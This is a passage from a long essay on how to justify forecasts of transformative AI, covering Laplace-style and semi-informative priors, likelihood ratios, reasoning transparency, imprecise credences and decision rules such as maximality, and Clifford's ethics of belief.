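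Karnofsky uses another Open Philanthropy study to answer the objection that excited technologists have always said AI was just around the corner. The study found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. On this account, there was only one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which is not enough to discredit every later forecast.

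### A prior worked in numbers

Laplace's rule, which treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, shows how such a prior works. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the forecaster starts with two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. Adding the 65 years of failure from 1956 to 2021 makes one success in 67 trials, so the rule gives a 1/67 chance of AGI in 2022, or about 1.5%.

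To get the chance of success at any time in the 15 years up to 2036, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failing in each year:

66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 66/81

The numbers in between cancel out, which leaves a 15/81 chance of success, or about 18.5%, slightly below the 20% quoted earlier for a period of 16 years.

The rule also implies that the scientists who founded the field in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those odds are too high for any ambitious research project. The 91% figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the report behind Open Philanthropy's figure of 8%, Davidson (2021) attributes the problem to the starting assumption. If the rule was far too optimistic in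 1956, it will still be too optimistic after 65 failures.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower chance of success in the first year, written 1/X. If the forecaster again pretends to have seen a single success, the chance of AGI in the next m years, after n years of failure, is:

m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which gives 15/379, or about 4%. Setting X to 100 gives 8.4%, and setting it to 1,000 gives 1.4%.

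The 8% figure comes from combining calendar years with two other measures of effort. A trial can also be a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials. Davidson's central estimates are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' time and 15% with computing power. He gives each method a weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, which produces a weighted average of 8.1%. His full calculation also allows for a later starting date and adjusts the weights to reflect the failures so far, and the result is still about 8%.

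With these priors, Karnofsky's own forecasts do not look very extraordinary:

| Date | Davidson's prior for AGI | Karnofsky's 2021 estimate for transformative AI | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| By 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| By 2100 | 20% | about 67% | about 8 |

If a medical test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8, and nobody would call that extraordinary evidence. The comparison is slightly unfair to Karnofsky because AI could transform the world without being AGI, so the right prior would be somewhat higher.

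Williams, however, was writing about the next few years. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the calendar-year version gives a chance of 3/372, or 0.8%, for the following three years. Raising that to even odds takes a ratio of more than 120. The versions based on researchers' time and computing power would require a smaller ratio, but Karnofsky's 2021 argument doesn't come close to meeting the burden of proof for such a short-term forecast. Anyone making one has to rely on what has happened since 2021.

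There has been plenty of evidence. Williams cites METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI systems complete half the time. The length of those tasks, measured by how long they take humans, has doubled every three or four months since 2024. The likelihood ratio for this evidence depends on how probable such progress would have been if AGI were still thirty years away, and we have no collection of such worlds in which to count how often it happens. Cotra describes science as a search for likelihood ratios so large that people's priors stop mattering. Evidence about AI capabilities may be reaching that point for some claims. For most forecasts, a sceptic can accept Bayes' rule, the prior and the measurements, and still dispute the ratio.

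### Are the priors arbitrary?

Davidson is frank about how much judgement went into the report. He based the 1/300 figure on comparisons with other ambitious projects, including 11 scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years, and with the rate at which earlier inventions transformed work. He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. He set the weights on the different methods by intuition. He also sometimes adjusted the inputs because the resulting probability seemed unreasonable, so the result partly reflects what he already thought was plausible.

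When Epoch AI's explanation appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one commenter called the prior "useless". The commenter argued that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to give that trial a probability, let alone to derive the chances of all later trials from it. Davidson had tried to answer this objection in an appendix, where he says that the trials are a convenience and that what matters is how the forecaster spreads probability over the total effort AGI might need. This is a fair reply to the complaint about first trials, but it doesn't show how to spread the probability.

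If the chance of building AGI was 1/300 in 1956, 65 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1/365. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is not a strong reason to think it is far away, which is a good reply to anyone who cites the field's past disappointments. But the historical record also gives little support to the 8%, which comes almost entirely from the assumption about how hard the problem is and from the forecasts of growing effort.

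But an arbitrary choice within limits can still rule out some forecasts. Suppose a sceptic in 2021 had put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.1%. To get that figure from the calendar-year version, X would have to be almost 15,000, so the sceptic would have needed to believe in 1956 that AGI would take about 15,000 years of effort to become as likely as not. Few people have a reason to believe that. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% is wide, but it excludes the confident dismissals that Karnofsky was trying to answer.

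A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, suggests testing the method by applying the same prior to other technologies of the same general kind, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or medicine that extends life faster than people age. If the prior gives each of 25 such projects a 4% chance over 15 years, about one should succeed. Someone would have to list the projects beforehand, and people could dispute the choice, but forecasters could at least learn whether the prior was badly wrong in general.

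### Scepticism that proves too much

Karnofsky distrusts some doubts because they would apply to any unfamiliar claim. Some people will presumably live in the most important century at some point, and a way of reasoning that would reliably persuade them that they don't must be flawed.

In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint about an argument by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. She had argued that nobody can specify the operations by which machines would build machines smarter than people, since anyone who could would have built them already, and that there is therefore no rational basis for concern. Häggström replies that this is true of every technology that doesn't yet exist. Her reasoning would rule out ordinary forecasts of economic growth, which depend on future inventions. It would also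 have justified the physicist Ernest Rutherford in saying, on 11 September 1933, that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine", a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The reply defeats Hattiangadi's argument in the form she gave it, but the nuclear example supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in August 1939, nobody could have shown that a bomb would work, but physicists had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier and had since measured the neutrons it releases. Their warning was a best guess backed by experiments. Szilard's 1933 idea had no such support, and many ideas about future technology have come to nothing. Karnofsky's point has a similar weakness. A rule that misleads the few people who live in an exceptional time may serve everyone else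 well, so whether to follow it depends partly on how much is at stake if it fails.

### Inaction is a bet too

Many readers of Karnofsky's series found no flaw in it but still wanted to wait. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky imagines one of them asking him to come back once hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached the kind of agreement that exists on climate change. He concedes that the people discussing these questions were few, similar to one another and insular. But no established field studies these questions, and he thought there wasn't time to wait for one. If greenhouse gas emissions had only just begun to rise and climate science did not exist, it would be a mistake to spend decades building the science before acting on emissions.

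A person who does nothing about a forecast is also acting on a view of the future, usually an unstated assumption that things will go on much as before. Suppose a student is deciding whether to abandon her degree to work on AI safety. By whatever measure she values, leaving makes her one unit worse off if transformative AI is decades away and four units better off if it arrives within five years. If p is her credence in the early date, leaving is better when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 20%. If she compares the options this way and stays, she is betting that p is below 20%, even if she declines to give a number.

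The argument counts against treating inaction as the neutral choice, and it is strongest when early and late dates for AGI call for different plans. Someone in AI policy who expects AGI within three years might join the government at once, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade becoming an expert. Unless some plan works tolerably well on every timeline, anyone choosing between these plans has to favor one timeline over the other.

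However, this argument does much less to justify any particular forecast. The student's choice shows only whether her credence is above or below 20%. She would do the same thing at 1% as at 19%, and having to decide by Friday doesn't make either figure better supported. A doctor who must treat an unconscious patient immediately may be right to act on a guess, but the emergency doesn't improve the diagnosis. Some decisions don't express a forecast at all. A jury may acquit a defendant without concluding that he is probably innocent, because it is following a rule about the burden of proof. People who want strong evidence before governments restrict anyone's freedom can say that they, too, are following a rule rather than making a forecast. They would still have to defend the rule by its consequences, including what happens if it delays action too long.

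Defenders of rough models add that good ones may come too late. If transformative AI is close, people need to act soon, but building and checking a model good enough to show this uses up the time they have. This dilemma is real, but how serious it is depends on the forecast itself. Waiting a year is very risky if there is a 30% chance that the opportunity to act will disappear during that year, but carries little risk if the chance is 1 in 365. Using urgency to excuse weak evidence for a short timeline therefore assumes that the timeline may well be short.

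Karnofsky recognises in *Bayesian Mindset* that high stakes make the problem worse. People often give an unlikely event a probability of 1% or 10% just because they don't trust themselves to go lower. He calls these "modesty probabilities". Someone can then argue that the event would be so important that even a 1% chance justifies a large effort, though nobody had any particular reason to expect it. The same reasoning would work for any sufficiently alarming story, so a forecaster who argues from the need to act has to show that the 1% is based on more than reluctance to say zero.

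Karnofsky gives a better reason for taking an unproven forecast seriously: it attracts criticism. He and his colleagues couldn't at first state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute it, so they wrote technical reports and paid outside experts to review them. He says it is hard to see how any true idea could win acceptance if nobody took ideas seriously before experts agreed on them. That justifies publishing and studying the idea, but not everything people might do because of it. Karnofsky accepts "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" in exchange for acting correctly when it matters most.

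### What good faith requires in practice

Readers can't see whether a forecaster is sincere, and Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, argues that society has no broad agreement on what would justify believing claims about the future. For good faith to matter to readers, it has to consist of things they can see the forecaster do.

In what Karnofsky calls the Bayesian mindset, a forecaster first turns an opinion into a prediction about something observable. "This bill is bad for America" might become "there will be a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years." The forecaster then gives the prediction a probability and, if no data are available, imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Karnofsky would not pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, and he would not sell one for $20, so he puts the probability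 between 20% and 80%, a range that more research can narrow.

The ticket makes people consider what they really expect, but it works badly for the most important AI forecasts. Nobody would be alive to collect on a ticket for human extinction. A ticket for transformative AI pays out in a world where $100 might buy far more or far less than it does today, so its price reflects more than the owner's credence. The theory behind the method doesn't help with accuracy either. Karnofsky cites many theorems to the effect that people whose choices avoid certain inconsistencies act as if they had probabilities and values, but a person can be perfectly consistent whether they put the risk of extinction at 0.01% or 90%.

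Readers also need to know what a number is based on. In *Reasoning transparency*, written as guidance for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) asks writers to say which considerations matter most to their conclusions, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have for it. The support might be a careful study of a paper, a skim of it, or a vague impression from conversations, and readers should be told which.

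Muehlhauser's examples, mostly from his own work, show how open an author can be about where an estimate came from. In one report he estimated what some medical research would cost, and added that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. In another he gave probabilities that various animals are conscious, beside a table of the factors that seemed relevant. He told readers that he had not calculated the probabilities from the table, as they might otherwise have assumed. He had started with his intuitions, asked himself what might be influencing them, and filled in the table afterwards.

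Muehlhauser also attached checkable predictions to some vague claims. He described seven medical trials as "only moderately pragmatic", meaning that they only partly resembled ordinary medical practice, and predicted in a footnote how they would score on a specific test of that quality. According to Open Philanthropy's guidance, such predictions let readers tell exactly what the writer is claiming, but readers should not assume that the predictions are well calibrated.

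An honest forecaster also has to admit mistakes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses someone who put a risk at 0.1% last year and puts it at 10% now, and advises that person to say "oops". A consistent forecaster's credence today must equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, because otherwise they should change it now. Someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%, since a larger chance would push the average above 0.1%. If they do reach 10%, either something very surprising has happened or the first figure was wrong. Similarly, published forecasts that keep moving in one direction suggest that the forecaster has been ignoring something predictable.

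Finally, the forecaster has to seek out critics and answer them. Three academics reviewed Davidson's report, which links to their reviews and has an online tool where readers can enter their own assumptions. *AI 2027* likewise comes with public code and corrections to errors that critics found. Karnofsky discloses that two of the reports behind his argument about the burden of proof, the projection of explosive growth and the history of excitement about AI, had no outside review of their own.

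Even people who recommend openness limit it. In *How we're thinking about openness and information sharing*, Open Philanthropy explained that it had decided not to publish enough of its thinking for outsiders to understand and criticise the reasoning behind every decision. Muehlhauser's guidance allows a writer to say that a view rests on private conversations and can't be fully explained, which is honest but leaves the reader with little more than the writer's word.

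### Truer, or only easier to criticise?

Some of these habits can improve a forecast directly. Karnofsky says that people who practise on questions with known answers soon become less overconfident. Anyone who writes down what would have to be true for AGI to arrive by 2036 may also notice a step they can't defend. But Karnofsky describes the Bayesian mindset as an early-stage idea with little evidence or track record. The practice questions usually have answers that can be checked, and forecasters who become less overconfident by practising on them may still have no idea how hard it is to control a superintelligent machine.

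Stating an assumption makes a forecast more accurate only if someone competent examines it, finds the mistake and persuades the forecaster to change the number. Outside reviewers help, but when the forecaster's own organisation chooses and pays them, they may miss objections that a hostile expert would raise. Cotra notes that scientific institutions rely on rules such as peer review and reproducible results partly because nobody can verify personal virtue on a large scale. Openness can also mislead, because a long report full of candid caveats looks trustworthy and may leave a reader more confident in its central number than its author is.

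Karnofsky's use of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model shows what the habits can and can't do. The model estimates when it will become affordable to train an AI system as large as a human brain. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) agrees with most criticisms of it. The model treats computing power as the only real obstacle and assumes a training method that developers will almost certainly not use, so he uses it only to set rough limits on what he finds reasonable. He says "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" usually means 60 to 65% to him, but he lowered this to 50% for transformative AI by 2060 because of the burden of proof. For 2036, he had little sympathy with anyone below 10% or above 50%.

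In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a point of no return by 2036, with transformative AI to follow within five years. He saw several plausible routes to that point, any one of which would be enough. Karnofsky answered that people could have listed several routes in 1970 or 1990 too, and that more than a year after the language model GPT-3 was released, nobody seemed to have got it to do economically useful work in anything like the way a person does. Kokotajlo listed the advances that made 2021 different, but conceded that he might have been just as excited in 2006 and that he could only find out by having his memory wiped and being sent back.

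Both men explained their reasons, admitted weaknesses and answered each other directly, so readers could see exactly where they disagreed. Five years later, AI agents do a great deal of economically useful work, and progress has gone more as Kokotajlo expected. But a reader in 2021 could not have told from either man's honesty which of them to believe.

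## The case against any single probability

In 2021 Karnofsky had little sympathy with anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 below 10% or above 50%. Such a range can be read to mean that reasonable people may differ, but each should settle on a number. Opponents of any single probability think one person's honest credence can be the whole range. If the evidence rules out 5% and 70% but gives no reason to prefer 20% to 35%, a forecaster who announces 20% has added something that didn't come from the evidence. These opponents share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that anyone can prove such a forecast, and they think no one can reach an exact best guess either.

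Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) explains the appeal of this view before rejecting it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next thing will be toothpaste? You have no statistics on such bags, and no symmetry to rely on, as you would with the two sides of a coin. It seems wrong to answer 54%, or 18%, and more natural to answer something like "10 to 80%". On this view, a faster computer or a better brain wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't single out one number.

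### Credence as a set of probabilities

The usual theory represents a person's beliefs with one probability function, p, which gives every claim X a number p(X) between 0 and 1. The theory of imprecise credence uses a set of such functions, P. The credence in X is then the set of values that the members of P give it:

P(X) = {p(X) : p is a member of P}

Philosophers often compare the set to a committee, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. Each member has an exact credence in every claim, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' credences that AGI will arrive by 2031 range from 10% to 60%, their credences that it will not arrive by then range from 40% to 90%. A person with such a wide range can still make many comparisons, because the members all agree on them. For example, every member will think AGI by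 2036 at least as likely as AGI by 2031.

An imprecise credence is different from a wide spread of dates. A forecaster who thinks AGI could arrive at any time between 2027 and 2070 may still have an exact probability for each year and an exact median.

When new evidence arrives, each committee member applies Bayes' rule. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would move the committee's range for AGI by 2031 from 10–60% to about 47–92%. If the members also disagreed about the strength of the evidence, and gave ratios from 2 to 8, the new range could run from about 18% to 92%. Every member's credence would rise, but the range would widen from 50 to about 74 percentage points.

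A range from 0 to 100% would never move, because evidence can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, and the other probabilities would always fill the space between. A person who began in complete ignorance could therefore learn nothing. Some defenders of imprecise credences, including the philosopher Susanna Rinard, conclude that nobody should be in that state. Forecasters who claim to know nothing about when AGI will arrive should probably accept some limits on their range, however loose.

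### Joyce on the weight of evidence

The philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise credences by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose you have watched a coin land heads on 50 of 100 tosses, and you know nothing about a second coin except that it may be biased. The evidence about each coin is evenly balanced, so the usual theory gives both a 50% chance of heads, even though you know far more about the first. Joyce would represent the first belief with exactly 50% and the second with a range, which could be as wide as 0–100% if the coin could have any bias. He writes that such ranges "are the proper response to unspecific evidence".

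Defenders of exact credences can also distinguish the coins by how much one more toss would change their estimates. Under Laplace's rule, the first coin's chance of heads is 51/102, and another head raises this only to 52/103, or 50.5%. For the second coin, one head raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3. A forecaster could likewise say "35%, but a single surprising result could double it", which gives readers some idea of the weight of the evidence without using a range.

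This reply doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the first coin. An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg makes the preference harder to dismiss. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If they always choose the bet they think likelier to win, the first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. No single assignment of probabilities allows both, but a committee that puts red at exactly 1/3 and blue anywhere from 0 to 2/3 does allow such choices. The experiment doesn't prove that people's credences are imprecise, however, because they may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

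The width of a range isn't a reliable measure of ignorance either. If two trustworthy witnesses contradict each other, you can have plenty of evidence and still need a wide range. Much of the disagreement about AI is like this. Forecasters have years of data on AI progress, some of it pointing to rapid change and some to slow adoption. Readers can't tell from a range of 10% to 60% whether the forecaster has too little evidence or a lot of conflicting evidence.

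### Poker without the rules

*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay by the pseudonymous Violet Hour, argues that the problem often begins before anyone assigns a probability. A good poker player can estimate the chance that an opponent holds a certain hand because they know the rules, the contents of the deck and something about how people bet. Someone at the table who had never heard of a card game could still list whatever possibilities came to mind, attach a probability to each and choose the action with the best expected result. It would be wiser to ask what everyone is doing, because they need to find out what could happen before they can usefully say how likely it is.

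Violet Hour's essay responds to Karnofsky's advice to turn opinions into numbers. Violet Hour accepts exact probabilities for wars in the near future, because whatever drove leaders to war in the past will probably do so again, but is sceptical of most AGI timelines because experts on AI don't agree on what drives the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the "biological anchors" model because he denied that anyone knows how much computing power produces a given result. Entering different figures into the model would not resolve that objection. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report on existential risk from AI also disputed how he had divided the question, as well as his answers. Violet Hour fears that a habit of exchanging probabilities makes such disagreements look like differences over a number.

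The poker comparison is limited because someone at the table knows the rules and can explain them, whereas nobody can do that for advanced AI. People may have to act while they are still learning, and they need some sense of which possibilities are likely in order to decide what to investigate first. The example shows why a newcomer's first estimate has little value, but not that a forecaster who has studied the subject for years should refuse to give one.

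### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Many defenders of exact credences argue that a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power would have an exact probability for every claim, so a person who wants to reason well should come as close to that as possible. Violet Hour replies with the theory of second best, a result from economics. When one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse. Suppose a monopoly pollutes a river. Perfect competition and a tax on pollution would be ideal, but if the government can't impose the tax, breaking up the monopoly may increase production and, with it, pollution.

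The researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar point in a dialogue. Alice has learned that an ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis, and asks Bob whether she should too. Bob says she shouldn't bother with far-fetched ones. She asks whether each hypothesis should at least describe the entire universe, as an ideal reasoner's would, and Bob says this is far too hard for a person. Each time, Bob advises Alice to imitate the ideal less closely, and he relies on common sense to decide where.

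An ideal reasoner would consider every way the next five years could go before putting the chance of AGI by 2031 at 37%, but a person who gives that number has considered almost none of them. The person may still benefit from the exercise, as Karnofsky claims people do when they practise on questions with known answers, but that is a claim about human psychology and needs its own evidence. The comparison with an ideal reasoner also doesn't settle whether people should use ranges instead. Nobody has shown that people who think in ranges make better decisions than people who make themselves choose a number.

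### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) draws a much more radical conclusion from the limits of human foresight. DiGiovanni is concerned with "unawareness", which takes two forms. People describe some possible outcomes too vaguely to evaluate them, and they have not thought of others at all. "AI takes over" covers many futures, some perhaps far worse than others, and a forecaster who gives it a probability has not said which of them are likely.

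The argument is about impartial altruists, who care about everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni holds that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need a reason to expect that a better-informed version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. DiGiovanni thinks everyone's picture of the consequences is too coarse to provide such a reason, and concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. For example, research on controlling AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also speed up the technology, make companies complacent or change the outcome of an unforeseen conflict.

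DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because not knowing which are larger is different from knowing that they are equal. If they did balance exactly, discovering a single new consideration would upset the balance.

Ngo objects that ordinary decisions also involve vague models and unforeseen effects, yet nobody concludes that people have no reason to do anything. A chess player, for instance, can have a good reason to protect the king without knowing what a perfect player would do. DiGiovanni trusts intuition when people understand in depth how their actions produce results and have succeeded consistently in similar situations. Chess players meet both conditions, but people trying to improve the whole future meet neither. They have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad.

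Some people dispute that history. In *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant recalled that people there used to talk constantly about undiscovered "crucial considerations". The participant thought current discussions were mostly a more precise version of those in 2016. If so, there may be few such considerations left to find, although people might also have stopped finding them because they stopped looking. DiGiovanni said the problem comes mostly from undeveloped theory, which suggests that research could reduce it.

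Unawareness is a smaller problem for a timeline than for a judgement about the whole future. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI, for example, describes an event whose occurrence people could check. Causes nobody has thought of might still bring that event forward or delay it, which may be a good reason to widen the range. But a forecaster can understand the question without imagining how the rest of history will go.

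### Choosing with a range

The student who was deciding whether to abandon her degree gains four units by leaving if transformative AI arrives within five years, and loses one unit if it is decades away. If p is her credence in the early date, the expected value of leaving, which is each payoff multiplied by its probability, is:

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

Staying is worth 0. Now suppose her credence is anywhere from 10% to 60%. Leaving has an expected value of −0.5 at 10%, so she should stay, and 2 at 60%, so she should leave. The two options tie at 20%.

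A popular rule for such cases, maximality, forbids an option only if some alternative is better according to every member of the committee. Here staying is better according to the members below 20% and leaving is better according to those above 20%, so the rule permits both. DiGiovanni (2025), *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the same test to actions whose consequences people understand only coarsely. In that case, the members of the committee are different plausible ways of filling in the missing details.

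Maximality and its rival rules give different results when there is a third option. Suppose the student could take a year out, which would gain her one unit if AI arrives early and lose her 0.3 if it doesn't.

| Option | Expected value | At 10% | At 20% | At 35% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 5p − 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a year out | 1.3p − 0.3 | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

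Maximality permits the year out, because it beats leaving at 10% and beats staying at 60%. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits only options that are best at some probability in her range, and the year out never is. Under a cautious rule that compares each option's lowest expected value, she should stay. Under a rule that uses the midpoint of her range, 35%, she should leave. People who agree completely about the evidence can therefore disagree about what to do.

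If the student's credence is imprecise, she can stay without betting that p is below 20%, so her choice does not reveal a hidden number. Defenders of the honest best guess said that she is making that bet if she compares expected values and stays. But suppose that leaving came with a bonus of 0.1 units whatever happened. Someone whose credence was exactly 20% would have been indifferent before and would now leave. For the imprecise student, the bonus lowers the dividing line only to 18%, which is well inside her range, so the rule still permits her to stay.

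### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that this freedom leads to absurd choices. His own example concerns rain, but one can adjust the stakes to fit the student's range. She hears in advance that she can take or refuse two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A costs her $15 if transformative AI arrives early, and otherwise pays her $10.
- Bet B pays her $20 if transformative AI arrives early, and otherwise costs her $5.

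Bet A is attractive if her credence is below 40%, and bet B if it is above 20%. Both thresholds fall inside her range, so maximality permits her to refuse A and then B. But accepting both would earn her $5 whatever happens. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both, assuming she cares only about money and her beliefs don't change between the bets.

Elga considers several ways to avoid the mistake. The midpoint rule prevents it, but makes her behave much as though she had an exact credence, which removes the point of having a range. She could also treat refusing A as a commitment to accept B. Elga objects that B offers the same gains and losses whether or not she has refused A, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about money.

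Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument fails against one rule, which is to maximise the lowest expected value. A person following this rule foresees that if she accepts A, she will also accept B and be sure of $5, but if she refuses A, she will also refuse B and get nothing, so she accepts both. The same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant, which is a drawback for a forecaster.

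Other philosophers reject Elga's premises. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that he assumes too much about rationality and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. DiGiovanni denies that rational people must judge each choice without regard to the choices they have already made. The student can also compare whole plans before the first bet. Every member of her committee prefers accepting both bets to refusing both, so maximality forbids refusing both. She risks doing so only if she decides on the bets one at a time. A foundation that reviews each grant separately faces the same risk. It might reject one project that would help if AI arrives early and another that would help if it arrives late, even though funding both would be better than funding neither on any timeline.

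A post on the Effective Altruism Forum cites Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* as a reason not to worry about unawareness. Even if Elga is right, his conclusion helps AI forecasters very little. He says that a perfectly rational person has an exact credence, but he leaves open that the same evidence may permit many different ones. One forecaster could rationally hold 20% and another 35%, and the evidence would not favor either.

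### Paralysis

Whether a person with a range of probabilities can decide depends on the stakes, though another common complaint is that she can never decide anything. If the student stood to gain 20 units instead of four from an early date, leaving would be better at any credence above about 5%, and every member of her committee would tell her to leave. If she stood to gain only half a unit, leaving would be better only above 67%, and they would all tell her to stay. Her range leaves the decision open when the gain is between two-thirds of a unit and nine units.

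That is a large gap, and it would be larger for catastrophe. If a government's credence in an AI disaster ranged from 0.1% to 10%, both strict regulation and almost none would be permissible. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that if the evidence doesn't settle the choice, a theory that implied otherwise would be worse. The government could still decide on other grounds, such as fairness or its duties to its citizens. DiGiovanni argues similarly that even if impartial altruists are clueless, rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can guide people who can't tell which action is best for the whole future. But a rule that permits both options also lets people choose the one they already preferred, and an official who prefers inaction can usually find a range wide enough to allow it.

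### Should forecasters publish ranges?

DiGiovanni discussed this online with one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The scenario's timelines model requires many judgements about quantities nobody has measured, and it turns them into an exact probability for each date. DiGiovanni objected that success at ordinary forecasting doesn't show that people's intuitions about such unfamiliar events are reliable enough to support exact figures. On DiGiovanni's view, a modeller who hesitates between 40 and 50 for some quantity, and can't say why one is better, should run the model with both. DiGiovanni still thought some forecasts could be ruled out, such as a median of 2060 for AGI, because progress was too fast.

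The reply was that this argument would count against giving a median for any unprecedented event, and that forecasters have done reasonably well as events become less familiar. The *AI 2027* forecaster agreed that nobody can determine the model's inputs precisely, but didn't think this made the work less valuable. Its main purpose was to offer a new framework for thinking about timelines, and the numbers were largely meant to explain the authors' reasoning more openly than words alone could. DiGiovanni answered that if the authors' real beliefs are imprecise, it is more open to publish a range, which is still numerical and can still go into a model.

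The forecaster's defence justifies building a numerical model, because readers can see which assumptions matter and change them, but it doesn't justify an exact result, since running the model with several sets of inputs produces a range just as easily. A better defence of a single probability is that ranges have arbitrary edges. If nobody can say why the answer is 35% and not 36%, nobody can say why a range should stop at 60% and not 61%. This matters less than it seems when the edges are far from any probability at which the decision would change. Moving the top of the student's range from 60% to 61% changes nothing she may do, whereas moving an exact credence from 19% to 21% reverses her choice. If the bottom of her range were 19%, moving it to 21% would also change what she may do.

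Ranges are also harder to score. Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their real credence. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues to show that no scoring rule gives people with imprecise credences the same strict incentive. They direct the result against Joyce, who also holds that accuracy makes credences rational. A tournament for AI forecasts therefore can't simply reward honest ranges as it rewards honest numbers. A forecaster who always answered "0 to 100%" would never be wrong, so the organisers would have to decide how heavily to penalise wide ranges.

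Some forecasters publish a range, as the AI Futures Project did with its 35 to 65% for AI able to automate all white-collar work. Such a range could be one person's imprecise credence or a disagreement between colleagues who each have an exact one. Readers need to know which, because colleagues might resolve a disagreement by comparing their reasons, while an imprecise credence should narrow only with better evidence.

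## The case for letting the standard depend on the use

Whether a forecaster gives 35% or a range from 10% to 60%, someone has to decide if the forecast is supported well enough to use. On the fourth view, that question has no general answer. A student choosing a career, a foundation choosing a grant and a government considering a ban may all read the same forecast, but a mistake would harm them and other people to very different degrees. People who hold this view think some uses require rigorous justification, while good-faith inquiry is enough for others.

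### Clifford's ship and James's forced choice

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old vessel full of emigrants across the ocean. He suspects it needs repairs, but they are expensive, so he persuades himself that a ship which has survived so many voyages will survive another. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the deaths, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford concluded that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for every one, to believe anything upon insufficient ...".

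The unsupported belief in Clifford's story is that the ship is safe, so his demand for evidence applies to that belief. The owner only suspected danger, but Clifford still expected him to look into it. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a powerful AI system needs evidence that the system is safe, even if nobody can prove how likely a disaster is. Clifford's rule doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient. *Can Beliefs Be Unethical?*, a University of Notre Dame teaching guide to the essay, defines "sufficient" as enough for a particular purpose. A quick look at the hull might be enough for crossing a harbour but far too little for an ocean voyage with hundreds of people on board.

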